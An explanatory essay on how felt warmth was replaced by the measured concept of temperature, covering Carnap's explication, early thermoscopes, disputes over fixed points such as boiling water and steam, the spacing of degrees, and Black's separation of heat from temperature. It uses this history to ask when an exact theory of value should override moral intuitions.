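# How felt warmth became temperature, and when an exact value concept should override intuition

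## Felt warmth, exact concepts and the question about values

Felt warmth is how hot or cold something feels to a person, and temperature is the quantity that a thermometer measures. Water that feels hotter than other water nearly always has the higher temperature, but the same water can feel warm to one hand and cool to the other. If a person holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold water for a while, then puts both into a bowl of lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the hand that was in hot water and warm to the other. Locke discussed this case in the seventeenth century in *An essay concerning human understanding*.

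A thermometer in the bowl gives one reading, and almost everyone today trusts it over their hands. The obvious reason is that the same water feels different to each hand depending on where that hand has just been, so at least one hand is a poor guide to the water. This is evidence against touch, but it doesn't show that the thermometer is a good guide. The people who made the first thermometers had no better instrument to check them against, and they trusted the readings because these mostly agreed with what people felt. Later users trusted the same kind of instrument even when it contradicted what they felt. That reversal is part of the history of thermometry, and it is fair to ask whether the people who brought it about had good reasons.

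A similar question arises about values. In philosophy, an intuition is a judgement about a case that seems right before anyone applies a theory to it. Moral theories usually start from such judgements, for instance that pain is bad and more of it is worse. An exact theory built on them might measure how good an outcome is by adding up the benefits and harms to everyone in it. Given enough people with mild headaches, this theory implies that curing all the headaches is better than saving one person's life. To many people this seems plainly false. A defender of the theory can reply that the intuition misleads us, like the hand that came out of the hot bowl, and that we should trust the theory as we trust the thermometer. A critic can reply that the clash is evidence against the theory. The strength of the defender's reply depends partly on how the concept of temperature developed.

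### From "warm" to "temperature"

The German-American philosopher Rudolf Carnap used temperature as a standard example of explication, the replacement of an inexact everyday concept with an exact one that serves the same purpose better. He called the old concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. His longest account of the method is the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), which appeared in Czech as *O explikaci* (1968).

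Explication has two steps. The first is to make clear, with examples, which everyday use of a word is meant. Carnap's example is "salt" in the household sense, as opposed to the wider class of substances that chemists call salts. It makes sense to offer "sodium chloride" as the exact concept only after this clarification. For "warm", the first step would set aside warm welcomes and warm coats. The second step is to give explicit rules for using the new concept. Because the everyday concept is inexact, Carnap thought it made no good sense to ask whether the exact concept is right or wrong, only whether it is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than a rival.

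Carnap described the path to temperature in three stages. He imagined an early, unrecorded language whose speakers had only words like "hot", "warm" and "cold", which sort things into a few classes. The word "warmer" was a large improvement, because it let people compare two things that were both warm. With the concept of temperature, people could then assign each thing a number.

*Explicating 'Explication' via Conceptual Spaces* (De Benedetto, 2020) works through the stages with an imaginary experiment. A person compares ten buckets of water, two at a time, by dipping her arms into them. She can rank most of them, but the buckets in two of the pairs feel equally warm to her. She also describes each bucket as cold, tepid, warm or hot, and hesitates over the same two pairs. Then someone measures the water with a Celsius thermometer.

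| Place by touch, coldest first | Her description | Thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cold | 10°C |
| 2 (two buckets) | cold or tepid | 15°C and 16°C |
| 3 | tepid | 25°C |
| 4 (two buckets) | tepid or warm | 34°C and 35°C |
| 5 | warm | 50°C |
| 6 | warm | 61°C |
| 7 | hot | 68°C |
| 8 | hot | 80°C |

The thermometer preserves every ranking she made by touch and separates the pairs she could not tell apart. "Has the same temperature" also picks out a single level of warmth, which "feels the same" does not. Bucket A may feel the same as B, and B the same as C, while A feels colder than C.

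In this imaginary experiment, touch never contradicts the instrument. In Carnap's own example, it does. He enters a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and later from the cold outside. The room feels warmer to him the second time, but the thermometer shows no change. Nobody concludes from this that temperature is a bad replacement for "warmer". In the English text, which Österblom quotes in a thesis on explication, Carnap says "we have become accustomed to let the scientific concept overrule the prescientific one". "Accustomed" describes a habit, though, and there may or may not be good reasons for it.

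### Four requirements, and the whale

Carnap gave four requirements that an exact concept should meet to a sufficient degree. It should be similar enough to the old concept that people can use it in most cases where they used the old one. Temperature meets this requirement because the thing that feels warmer usually has the higher temperature. The new concept should also be exact, with explicit rules that tie it to a system of other scientific concepts. For temperature, these rules refer to the thermometer. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant useful for stating many general laws, and temperature appears in laws about gases and much else. Finally, it should be as simple as the other three allow.

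An exact concept does not have to be completely similar to the everyday one, and Carnap explained the disadvantages of making it so. One could define temperature so that two things have the same temperature whenever people feel no difference between them. That concept would be closer to the everyday one, but it would complicate both the methods of measurement and the laws, so physicists have no use for it.

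Carnap's best-known example of a large departure from everyday use is "fish". He said the everyday word meant roughly an animal that lives in water, which included whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this with a concept that Carnap labelled "piscis", which covers cold-blooded vertebrates that have gills throughout life and so excludes whales and seals. In De Benedetto's version of the example, the mudskipper, a fish that spends some of its time on land, is a borderline case of an animal that lives in water but a clear case of piscis.

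Zoologists could have chosen an exact concept of fish that included whales. Österblom doubts that it could have been as exact, since many animals live in the sea only part of the time. Zoologists preferred piscis because animals with gills and cold blood have far more in common with one another than animals that merely live in water, so the narrower concept supports more general statements. Carnap insisted that this did not refute the people who had called whales fish. Those people were right by the meaning they gave the word. Factual discoveries motivated the zoologists to change a rule of language.

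How far a new concept may depart from an old one therefore depends on its purpose. Brun (2015) observes in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that the everyday concept of fish is still perfectly good for fishmongers. Astronomers made a similar trade-off in 2006, when the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that kept eight familiar planets and excluded Pluto (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Explication*).

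In all these cases, the exact concept was adopted mainly because it was fruitful. Carnap thought that if people had been able to measure the expansion of mercury but had never found an important law involving temperature, scientists would have dropped the number and kept only an exact version of "warmer". He added that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact test, failed to find laws connecting it with anything else, and given it up.

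This is a warning for theories of value, because it is much easier to write an exact formula for the goodness of an outcome than to say what would play the part that the gas laws played for temperature. Some later philosophers have read fruitfulness more loosely. De Benedetto cites a proposal by Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck that a concept is fruitful if it makes reasoning more effective and more reliable. A concept of goodness might meet that standard, but to check, we would already need some way of telling good moral reasoning from bad.

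### Order, differences and multiples

Going from "warmer" to a number of degrees adds more than precision. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had organised a discussion group at Harvard with Carnap in 1940, published a classification of scales that shows what else is added. Three of his scale types matter for temperature.

An ordinal scale gives only order. The ranking of the buckets by touch is ordinal. Its places run from 1 to 8 in equal steps, but the thermometer shows that the temperature differences between neighbouring buckets vary from 5 to 16 degrees. Renumbering the places 1, 2, 50, 51 and so on would neither add nor lose information, as long as the numbers kept rising.

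An interval scale gives order and comparable differences. Celsius is an interval scale: the rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as the rise from 20°C to 30°C. Fahrenheit agrees, since each of these rises is 18 degrees Fahrenheit. The two scales are related by

$$F = \tfrac{9}{5}C + 32,$$

and a conversion of this form, which multiplies and then adds a constant, keeps equal differences equal.

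Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does not preserve multiples, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. A multiple that changes with the scale cannot be a fact about how hot something is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that this happens because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary and does not mark an absence of temperature.

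A ratio scale has a zero that is not arbitrary, so multiples on it are meaningful too. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero. Water at 10°C is at 283.15 kelvins and water at 20°C is at 293.15 kelvins, so the warmer water is about 3.5 per cent hotter. Twice the temperature of water at 10°C would be about 293°C.

Touch ranks things from colder to hotter fairly well, but it gives no good evidence that one ten-degree rise equals another, and none at all about whether one temperature is a multiple of another. So even if a thermometer never contradicted anyone's sense of touch, its scale would contain information that touch could not confirm. The same is true of the theory that weighs headaches against a life. Everyday judgements that one harm is worse than another only rank harms. To add up harms across many people, the theory also needs the sizes of those harms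 to be comparable, and its unwelcome conclusion depends on this extra structure. This does not make the conclusion wrong, since temperature has extra structure too, but agreement with ordinary judgements about which harm is worse is not enough to support it.

### When a value meets a new situation

Zoologists didn't have to redefine "fish", but changes in the world sometimes force people to decide how to define a concept. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) give the example of death in *Concept Extrapolation*. They write that before the twentieth century, people defined death as the stopping of the heart. This was easy to check, and the other features of death came with it: the person never responded again, and the brain began to decay. Medical advances then made it possible for a patient's heart to stop during surgery and for the patient to be walking about the next day. The general definition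 today is brain death, and "clinical death" is still the name for the old criterion. If doctors learned to rebuild a human brain, the definition would have to change again.

Value extrapolation means extending a value, or a concept that a value depends on, to situations unlike those in which people formed it. For example, the ban on killing depends on the concept of death, and anyone who applied the ban using the old definition of death would have to count transplant surgeons as killers. Franklin and colleagues, among them Stuart Armstrong, developed the idea of value extrapolation for artificial intelligence, but people faced the problem of defining death independently of AI.

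*Value Extrapolation*, a reference entry by pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness on the website LessWrong, uses the phrase differently, for an account of what people would value under ideal circumstances, with full information about their own motives. That account concerns which values people would end up with, whereas the example of death is about what a value they already hold requires in a new case.

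Franklin and colleagues want the extended concept to preserve as much of the old meaning as possible. Carnap considered a requirement of this kind and rejected it as too strong, because it would have ruled out piscis. His looser standard suits zoology, where little depends on the word "fish". It is riskier with a concept like death, because people who want to prevent death care about something the old concept referred to, and a new concept could be more fruitful but no longer refer to it.

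### Correction and separation

When an instrument and a feeling disagree, people may keep the instrument and still reach either of two conclusions about the feeling. In correction, they judge that the feeling was wrong about the quantity the instrument measures. In separation, they find that the feeling and the instrument register different things, and that each has its own uses.

In Carnap's example of the heated room, the visitor appears to correct himself when he says he was wrong to believe that the room was warmer the second time. But Carnap also says that the word "warmer" has changed its meaning. It used to rest on a comparison of sensations, and now it means "having a higher temperature". On the old meaning, as Österblom remarks, it would presumably have been contradictory to say that a room felt warmer but wasn't. So the visitor's first judgement is an error only by the new meaning.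 This seems at odds with Carnap's whale example, where he says that the earlier speakers were right.

One way to justify the difference is by what people were trying to find out. Someone who called a room warm was often trying to describe the room, whose warmth a thermometer measures better than skin does, whereas someone who called a whale a fish was not guessing about its gills. Similarly, a physician who felt a patient's skin was using the hand only as a means of finding out about the fever. Gänger (2025), in *38°C*, quotes a Brazilian textbook of 1870 in which the physician João Vicente Torres Homem told readers that feeling the skin with the hand was no longer sufficient, since a physician "might easily deceive himself".

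By contrast, if a bather wants to know whether the water will be pleasant and it feels too cold, a reading of 30°C does not show that the bather is wrong. Locke's explanation of the two hands also suggests separating felt warmth from temperature. According to Ayers, Locke held that sensations of heat and cold correspond to an increase or decrease of motion in the particles of the sense organs, not to an absolute amount of it. If so, the sensation in each hand accurately reflects what is happening to that hand, and neither sensation measures the temperature of the water. Explication allows this separation, since several exact replacements for one concept can coexist for different purposes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap.

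If thermometry mainly corrected judgements of felt warmth, the defender of an exact moral theory has a precedent for telling people that a strong intuition is mistaken. If it mainly separated temperature from felt warmth, the precedent is much weaker. The theory might measure something real, such as total benefit, while the intuition about the headaches concerns something else, such as what people owe to someone whose life is in danger. P. F. Strawson raised a similar worry when he complained that explication changes the subject. Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, description and enlightenment*, defend his complaint by arguing that people shape their concepts to fit their needs. Greater exactness would therefore not be enough to settle the matter in the theory's favour. Its defender would also have to show that the intuition was an attempt to judge the same thing that the theory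 measures.

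## From touch to thermoscopes and fixed points

A thermoscope shows which of two things is hotter but has no numbered scale. The earliest ones worked with air. Benedetto Castelli, a pupil of Galileo, described the principle in a letter of 1638, quoted in Museo Galileo's *Letter by Castelli on the invention of the thermoscope*. More than thirty-five years earlier, he had watched Galileo take a glass flask the size of a small hen's egg, with a long neck as thin as a barley stalk. Galileo warmed the flask in his hands, turned it upside down and lowered its mouth into a vessel of water. When he took his hands away, the water climbed more than a palm's length up the neck.

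The heat of Galileo's hands had made the air in the flask expand, and some of it had escaped. As the flask cooled, the remaining air contracted, and atmospheric pressure on the water in the vessel pushed some of it up the neck. After that, warmer surroundings made the trapped air expand and push the water down, while cooler surroundings let the water rise. A high column therefore meant cold, the reverse of a modern thermometer.

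By 1612 the physician Santorio Santorio had such an instrument in Padua and was using it to compare the warmth of the air in different places and of different parts of the body. He recorded the height of the water with a pair of dividers. Giovanni Francesco Sagredo, a Venetian friend of Galileo's, heard about the instrument that June and within about two weeks could assemble ten in an hour.

Watching the water move does not reveal what causes it. In 1604 the Dutch machine maker Cornelis Drebbel built a device on the same principle for James I of England and presented it as a perpetual motion machine. Inventors of such machines generally claimed that the water followed the tides. To read the water as a sign of warmth, someone had to notice that it fell when the flask was near things that felt warm and rose when it was near things that felt cold. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of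 science, wrote *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the main philosophical study of this history. In *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, from The HPS Podcast, he says that people thought the thermoscope useful in the first place because it agreed with their sensations.

That agreement was a good reason to think that the thermoscope responded to warmth, but not that it responded to warmth alone. The water also moved with the weather. A three per cent fall in atmospheric pressure expands the trapped air about as much as warming it by nine degrees Celsius. Galileo and Sagredo noticed that readings differed in situations that seemed identical, but they looked for the cause in the shape of the glass and the thickness of the liquid. Sagredo also compared three instruments of different sizes, up to eight times a day for almost a year, until he could predict two of the readings from the third to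 within two or three of his own degrees. All three readings could still be misleading, because a change in pressure moved the water in every instrument.

### The first disagreements with touch

Before the thermoscope, people commonly believed that well water was warmer in winter than in summer, because it felt warmer to the hand and steamed in winter. Galileo already doubted the argument from steam, since linen drying in the sun also steams in winter and not in summer. In February 1615 Sagredo wrote to him that the instruments clearly showed the water to be much colder in winter, although the senses suggested otherwise.

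*Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change* (Norsen, 2010) gives two similar cases. Early thermometer users found that the air in caves and cellars was not warmer in winter than in summer, although it felt warmer. In 1710, an experimenter left a bellows beside a thermometer for some hours, which would have brought the air inside it to room temperature, and then blew that air on the bulb. The reading did not change, although moving air feels cool on the skin.

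Such conflicts did not arise at first because, as Norsen points out, comparing two glasses of water, or the breath of two patients, holds everything constant except warmth. Sagredo, however, was comparing well water across seasons. Anyone who judged it by touch had to rely on memory and on a hand that was itself warmer in July than in January. A thermoscope's mark could be written down. Because the instrument was so sensitive to pressure, one summer reading and one winter reading would still have been poor evidence, but Sagredo had two years of records.

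### How an instrument can correct touch

Sagredo's reasoning seems circular. His only reason to trust the thermoscope was that it agreed with touch, but he used it to conclude that touch was wrong about the wells. Agreement with touch seems worthless if touch is unreliable, and there is nothing to correct if it is reliable.

Locke's case of the two hands in lukewarm water provides evidence against touch without using an instrument. If the person swaps the positions of their hands in the bowl, the cool and warm feelings move with the hands, so the difference is not in the water. No instrument could agree with touch in every case, because touch gives conflicting results for the same water. A thermoscope does not have this problem, and Chang says scientists came to trust it over sensation because it was consistent.

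The thermoscope deserved trust because it agreed with touch in the many cases where touch was steady, and gave one reading where touch gave two. Consistency alone would not have been enough, since a flask with a blocked neck gives the same reading everywhere and nobody should prefer it to a hand. Touch can be reliable enough to show that an instrument responds to warmth without being reliable enough to settle every comparison.

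Chang calls this attitude the principle of respect. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on his book, quotes him as saying that people use instruments with "a respect for sensation as a prior standard", although sensation does not have unconditional authority. On his account, the later standard must show "sufficient agreement" with the earlier one, where "sufficient" means that its users intend to respect the earlier standard as far as is plausible. Nobody deduces the later standard from the earlier one or reaches it by simple generalisation, and the two need not even be consistent.

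The principle of respect is part of a longer process that Chang calls epistemic iteration, in which people start from an imperfect standard and use its results to correct it. He describes the process as "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one", which people create to achieve certain aims. The first column of the table lists his stages for the early history of temperature.

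| Standard | Why people accepted it | What they corrected with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: bodily sensation of hot and cold | They already relied on it | |
| Stage 2: thermoscope | It mostly agreed with sensation | Beliefs based on touch, such as the belief about wells |
| Stage 3a: numbered thermometer, with freezing and boiling water as fixed points | Both events seemed to happen at a steady reading | The belief that water always boils at the same temperature |
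| Stage 3b: numbered thermometer, with steam in place of boiling water | Steam gave nearly the same reading as boiling water and varied less | The position of the boiling mark on earlier thermometers |

Chang thinks any new measuring instrument has to go through something like this. The makers of the first electron microscopes checked them against light microscopes, then trusted them for details too fine for a light microscope to show. That case is easier than the thermoscope's, because the electron microscope mostly added to what the light microscope showed without contradicting it.

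Iteration can also fail. Chang's example is the alchemists' search for a way to make gold, which started from assumptions that no later work could rescue. When iteration succeeds, the corrections get smaller and the results become stable enough to build on. Chang does not claim that the results approach an absolute truth, and philosophers disagree about whether they do.

The principle of respect explains why correcting touch with the thermoscope was not self-defeating. It sets no minimum for how much the two must agree, so someone attached to a bad instrument could always describe its disagreements with touch as corrections. This was not a serious danger in the early conflicts, because people could trace the disagreement to the state of the hand or the movement of the air. The word "correct" is also disputed, since Norsen holds that touch was never mistaken and simply responds to other things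 besides temperature.

A moral theory that rests on intuitions can likewise contradict some of them without undermining itself. But people had evidence against touch that did not come from the thermoscope. To dismiss the intuition about headaches and a life, a defender of the theory would need similarly independent evidence, such as a finding that people's answers change with the order in which they hear the cases.

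### The search for fixed points

A thermoscope can show that one room is warmer than another, but its owner cannot use it to tell someone in another city how warm either room is. Adding numbers does not help unless different makers set them by the same reference points. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that makers still graduated their thermometers "by Standards kept by each particular Workman", without reference to one another.

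They needed a fixed point, an event that always happens at the same temperature. In an early attempt, Sagredo set snow mixed with salt at 0, snow alone at 100 and the hottest part of the summer at 360. Anyone with snow and salt could try to reproduce the two lower marks, but not the top one, because it depended on the particular summer Sagredo had measured.

Later proposals for fixed points were just as varied. NYU lists more than twenty from between about 1600 and 1771. Otto von Guericke chose the first night frost. In 1688, Joachim Dalencé suggested melting butter, with deep cellars as an alternative, and in 1708 Philippe de la Hire used the cellars of the Paris Observatory. Isaac Newton used melting snow and the heat of blood. Around 1727, John Fowler set the upper point at the hottest water a person could bear with a hand held still in it, so his scale depended on touch. In the middle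 of the eighteenth century there were around thirty different scales, according to *Anders Celsius and the fixed points of the Celsius scale*.

Most of these events are not fixed. Butter varies in composition and softens over a range of temperatures, and the heat of a healthy body varies with the person and the time of day. A thermoscope can show this without numbered degrees. If the liquid stops at different marks for two healthy people, blood heat is not a fixed point. It is harder to show that a point is fixed. The liquid would stop at the same mark each time if neither the event nor the instrument changed, but also if both changed and the changes cancelled out. If several instruments all give steady marks, such a coincidence is less likely.

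By the 1770s most thermometer makers used freezing and boiling water as fixed points. Both were easy to produce almost anywhere, and thermometers seemed to return to nearly the same mark in each.

### The trouble with boiling water

George Adams, instrument maker to King George III, made a thermometer marked with two boiling points, "begins to boyle" at about 204°F and "boyles vehemently" at 212°F. The idea came from Newton, who had given different temperatures for gentle and violent boiling.

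Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan naturalist and one of Europe's leading authorities on thermometers, tried to find out what temperature water really has to reach to boil. The University of Cambridge's *De Luc's work on boiling* describes the experiments, which he published in 1772. He reasoned that vapour forms in the thin layer of water touching the hot vessel, and that this layer must be hotter than the rest. Because the layer was too thin to hold a thermometer, he let small drops of water fall into hot oil. He estimated from the temperature at which they exploded into vapour that the layer had to reach about 112°C.

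He then tried to bring a whole flask of water to the temperature of this layer by heating it slowly in an oil bath. The flask's neck was only about a centimetre wide, so that little heat would escape from the surface. The water boiled unusually, with occasional very large bubbles, some of which threw water out of the flask, while its temperature varied between 100°C and a little over 103°C.

De Luc suspected that dissolved air made ordinary water bubble too early, because water can evaporate into small bubbles of air before it is hot enough to form bubbles of its own. He boiled the air out, sealed the hot water in a tube so that it left a vacuum as it cooled, and shook the tube to release the remaining air. Putting in a thermometer let air back into the water, so he had to repeat the process with the thermometer already inside. This took four weeks, during which he rarely put the flask down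 and reported shaking it even while he ate, read, wrote and saw his friends. The airless water did not boil at 97.5°C in a vacuum. At normal atmospheric pressure it reached 112.2°C and then exploded into steam.

After all this, De Luc no longer knew what true boiling was. He could define it as the steady bubbling of a kettle, but then the boiling point belonged to water with air in it. Pure, airless water did not boil steadily at all, so it hardly had a fixed point to find.

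Thermometer makers had to account for the vessel, even though they could ignore airless water. In the 1810s the French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 101.232°C in glass and at 100.000°C in metal. Adding powdered glass to the glass vessel lowered the boiling temperature to 100.329°C, and adding iron filings lowered it to 100.000°C. He thought vapour formed less easily in glass because water clings more strongly to glass than to metal.

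François Marcet, a physicist in Geneva, tested this explanation in 1842. If it was right, water should boil below 100°C in a vessel whose surface held it even less strongly than metal did. According to the University of Cambridge's *19th-century theories of boiling*, water boiled at 99.85°C in his glass vessel scattered with drops of sulphur and at 99.7°C in one coated with a resin. Physicists had chosen the metal vessel partly because they thought it gave the lowest boiling temperature, but both of these temperatures were lower.

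The University of Cambridge's *The superheating race* describes how Marcet also got water past 105°C in glass he had treated with hot sulphuric acid, and how others then competed to heat liquid water further. Superheating means heating a liquid beyond its normal boiling point without its boiling. Donny reached 137°C in 1846 with airless water. In 1861 Dufour reached 178°C with drops floating in other liquids. The drops touched no solid surface, so clinging to the vessel could not be the main cause of superheating. Georg Krebs reached an estimated 200°C in 1869.

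Chang repeated several of these experiments and found the same effects, so the original results were not mistakes caused by poor equipment. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (2007) reports that boiling temperatures differed by more than 3°C between vessels, and that water with the air removed reached 108–109°C before it exploded.

Oddly, people discovered this with thermometers whose makers had assumed that water boils at a fixed temperature. The University of Cambridge's *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* explains how. Superheated water cools as soon as it starts to boil steadily, so Krebs's 200°C did not apply to water that was already boiling. Most people also boiled water containing air, in slightly dirty or rough vessels, and both conditions help water boil normally. The temperature was then steady enough to calibrate a thermometer, which people could use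 to study water under less ordinary conditions.

### Steam and dust

In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed seven men, including De Luc and the natural philosopher Henry Cavendish, to decide how thermometer makers should adjust the fixed points. The committee published its findings in 1777 in *The Report of the Committee Appointed by the Royal Society*, by Heberden, Planta and colleagues. Even the best makers placed the boiling point two or three degrees Fahrenheit higher on some thermometers than on others, and the committee identified two main causes.

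One was atmospheric pressure. By a rule that De Luc had worked out from experiments at different heights above sea level, a rise in the barometer from 29½ to 30½ inches of mercury raised the boiling point by 1.59°F. The other was the mercury in the thermometer's tube, which could be much cooler than the mercury in the bulb. Mercury expands by about one part in 11,500 for each degree Fahrenheit. If the part of the column between the freezing and boiling marks, which is 180 degrees long, is 100 degrees cooler than the bulb, the thermometer reads too low by

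$$\frac{180 \times 100}{11500} \approx 1.6 \text{ degrees.}$$

To deal with both causes, the committee set a standard pressure and recommended a method that Cavendish had proposed. The maker hangs the thermometer in a covered pot with its bulb above the boiling water, so that steam surrounds the bulb and nearly all the mercury in the tube. The steam leaves through a chimney with a loose tin plate on top. In the committee's trials, the reading hardly changed with how fast the water boiled, how deep it was, or whether the bulb was 3 or 21 inches below the cover. The reading still varied from day to day, usually by no more than a quarter of a degree, and the committee wrote, "We do not at all know what this difference could be owing to".

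Cavendish and De Luc disagreed about why steam should have a steadier temperature than the water it came from, as the University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?* explains. Cavendish argued that water next to a steam bubble cools as it evaporates into the bubble, so the steam comes out at the boiling point even if the rest of the water is hotter. De Luc replied that steam and water mix so closely that each should affect the other's temperature. He had also seen steam cool without condensing. The committee still recommended steam because the readings were steady, and allowed two methods that used water as alternatives. Marcet later gave stronger evidence for the recommendation. When he heated water to more than 105°C, the steam above it was only a few tenths of a degree over 100°C.

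Physicists came to explain the fixed "boiling point" by the pressure of water vapour. If water evaporates into a closed space until no more can evaporate, the pressure of the vapour depends only on its temperature, and at 100°C it equals normal atmospheric pressure. This relation is the same whether the vapour came from steady bubbling, an explosion or quiet evaporation at the surface, so the point could be fixed even though boiling itself varied.

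Around 1880 the Scottish meteorologist John Aitken found a further complication, that steam can cool below the temperature at which it normally condenses if there is no dust for droplets to form on. When he let steam into a large glass vessel of ordinary air, it cooled into droplets and formed a dense white cloud. No cloud formed when he first filtered the dust out of the air with cotton wool.

Chang infers that the steam point was no more fixed by nature than the boiling point of liquid water, and that Cavendish could rely on it because the air around him was dusty and nobody had thought to filter it. Chang adds that the water in the bottom of Cavendish's pot may itself have kept the steam from cooling below the steam point. Aitken's setup also differed from the committee's. He let steam into a vessel full of air, whereas the committee found that the thermometer reached its full height only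 after the steam had driven the air out of the pot. Aitken's experiment therefore shows that steam can cool below the steam point, but not how much the committee's method depended on dust.

### Three ways to defend a fixed point

Chang concludes that "if defensible fixed points do not occur naturally, they must be manufactured". Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that scientists learned to arrange vessels, pressures and instruments so that the boiling point stayed constant; they did not invent it by convention. Chang describes three ways of dealing with the variations that threaten a fixed point, and the history of boiling shows how each can go wrong.

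The most direct way to deal with the variation is to remove its cause, as the committee did when it surrounded the mercury in the tube with steam. This works only if people can tell which conditions are disturbances. De Luc thought that dissolved air was the main obstacle to true boiling, but when he removed it, the water stopped boiling steadily, so purifying the water in this way made the fixed point worse.

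People can correct for a cause they cannot remove if they can measure its effect, as the committee did with its rule for atmospheric pressure. But the correction is accurate only if the rule is. Fahrenheit already knew that the boiling point varied with atmospheric pressure, but he greatly overestimated the effect. The committee had a similar difficulty with the depth of the water. Deeper water is under more pressure, so it should be hotter when it boils, and it was, by about 0.06°F for each inch. But this was only about half the effect of the same increase in atmospheric pressure, and the committee declined to turn it into a general rule.

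Investigators may have to ignore small variations they cannot explain and hope that these do not matter. The committee did this with its day-to-day differences, and the steam point remained a fixed point. But a variation can be small only because nobody has yet tried the conditions that make it large. The difference of about one degree between glass and metal vessels was a mild case of the superheating that took Krebs's water to an estimated 200°C. Thermometer makers could safely ignore the difference as long as they boiled ordinary water in ordinary pots.

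## How the degrees between the fixed points were spaced

Once a thermometer has two fixed points, its maker still has to number everything between them. The easiest way is to mark 0 where the liquid stands in melting ice and 100 where it stands in steam, and then divide the tube between the marks into a hundred equal parts. Thermometers made in this way with mercury, alcohol and water agree at both fixed points, but not in between. NYU gives these readings for the same temperatures:

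| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagree between the fixed points because the two liquids expand by different laws. In his 1778 *Dissertation sur la comparaison des thermomètres*, Van Swinden put the expansion of alcohol between those points at about six times that of mercury, but pointed out that this only makes the degrees longer on an alcohol thermometer. De Luc had put a thermometer of each kind into one vessel of hot water and read both as the water cooled, on a scale from 0 at freezing to 80 at boiling. The alcohol fell by 6.2 degrees while the mercury fell from 80 to 75, but by only 3.9 while the mercury fell from 5 to 0. Van Swinden warned that if an observer's alcohol thermometer read 35 and a friend's mercury thermometer in another town read 40, the observer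 would conclude that his own town was five degrees colder when the two were equally warm.

At least one of the two liquids, mercury or alcohol, must expand unevenly as the temperature rises, but comparing them does not show which. *The Problem of Coordination* (Rudnyi, 2025) explains that each liquid appears to expand unevenly when the other is taken as the standard. Touch cannot settle the question because it only ranks temperatures as hotter or colder. At most it can count against water, which shrinks as it warms from 0°C to about 4°C, so a water thermometer ranks some temperatures near freezing in the wrong order.

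### The spacing problem

The spacing problem is how to number the degrees between fixed points when nobody can observe the quantity directly. Chang calls it the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). Suppose someone wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature. They cannot observe X, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. For this they need a law that gives the value of X for each value of Y:

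$$X = f(Y).$$

To discover or test the form of f by experiment, they would have to compare values of Y with values of X. But they have no values of X until they know f.

A maker who divides the tube into equal parts has already chosen a form for f. If the mercury stands at height $h_0$ in melting ice and $h_{100}$ in steam, the reading at height $h$ is

$$t = 100 \times \frac{h - h_0}{h_{100} - h_0},$$

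which assumes that equal rises of the mercury always mark equal rises of temperature. The fixed points do nothing to support this assumption. Suppose someone replaces every reading t on a mercury thermometer with

$$u = \frac{t^2}{100}.$$

The new numbers rise whenever the old ones do, and they are still 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling. But the old 25, 50 and 75 become about 6, 25 and 56. These are close to the readings of the water thermometer, so a person who trusted water could say that mercury's scale is the distorted one.

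Infinitely many other formulas would also keep the fixed points and the order. *Do we know what the temperature is?* (2016) therefore defines an empirical temperature scale as any numbering that preserves the order from colder to hotter, and says that physicists need "reasonably chosen auxiliary criteria" to turn such a scale into a physical quantity. A carpenter can check a ruler's spacing by laying the same stick against different parts of it. Ling (2022), however, notes in *How “Quantity” Disappeared from Philosophies of Measurement* that nobody can directly compare one degree with another elsewhere on the temperature scale, and the same problem arises for differences in utility and well-being.

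### Black separates heat from temperature

Heat offered a possible way round the problem because amounts of heat, unlike temperatures, can be added. Two cups of water at 50°C are still at 50°C when poured together, but they give out twice as much heat in cooling as one cup would. To use this fact, people first had to distinguish the amount of heat in a thing from its temperature.

The Scottish chemist Joseph Black distinguished the quantity of heat from its intensity around 1760. He published nothing on heat himself, but student notes of his lectures were circulating by 1767, according to *After chemistry and electricity, heat*. The lectures appeared in 1803, after his death, as *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry*. In them he criticised two Dutch professors, Herman Boerhaave and Pieter van Musschenbroek. They knew that a thermometer gives the same reading for everything that has stood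 long enough in one room, and had concluded that equal volumes of any material in the room contain equal amounts of heat. Black replied that they had confused the quantity of heat with its "general strength or intensity", which is what a thermometer shows.

His evidence was an experiment that Fahrenheit had carried out for Boerhaave, in which he mixed mercury and water. Black explained it with round numbers. If someone mixes equal volumes of water at 100 and 150 degrees, the mixture comes to 125. If the warmer liquid is mercury, the mixture comes to only 120. The mercury has cooled by 30 degrees and the water has warmed by 20, although the water has gained exactly the heat that the mercury lost. A given volume of mercury therefore needs only two-thirds as much heat as the same volume of water to warm by one degree:

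$$20 \times (\text{heat per degree for water}) = 30 \times (\text{heat per degree for mercury}).$$

Three volumes of mercury mixed with two of water do come to 125, whichever of them is the hotter.

The distinction was even plainer with ice. When Black put a lump of ice into an equal quantity of water at 176°F, he ended up with water just ready to freeze. The hot water had lost 144 degrees' worth of heat, all of which had melted the ice without raising its temperature.

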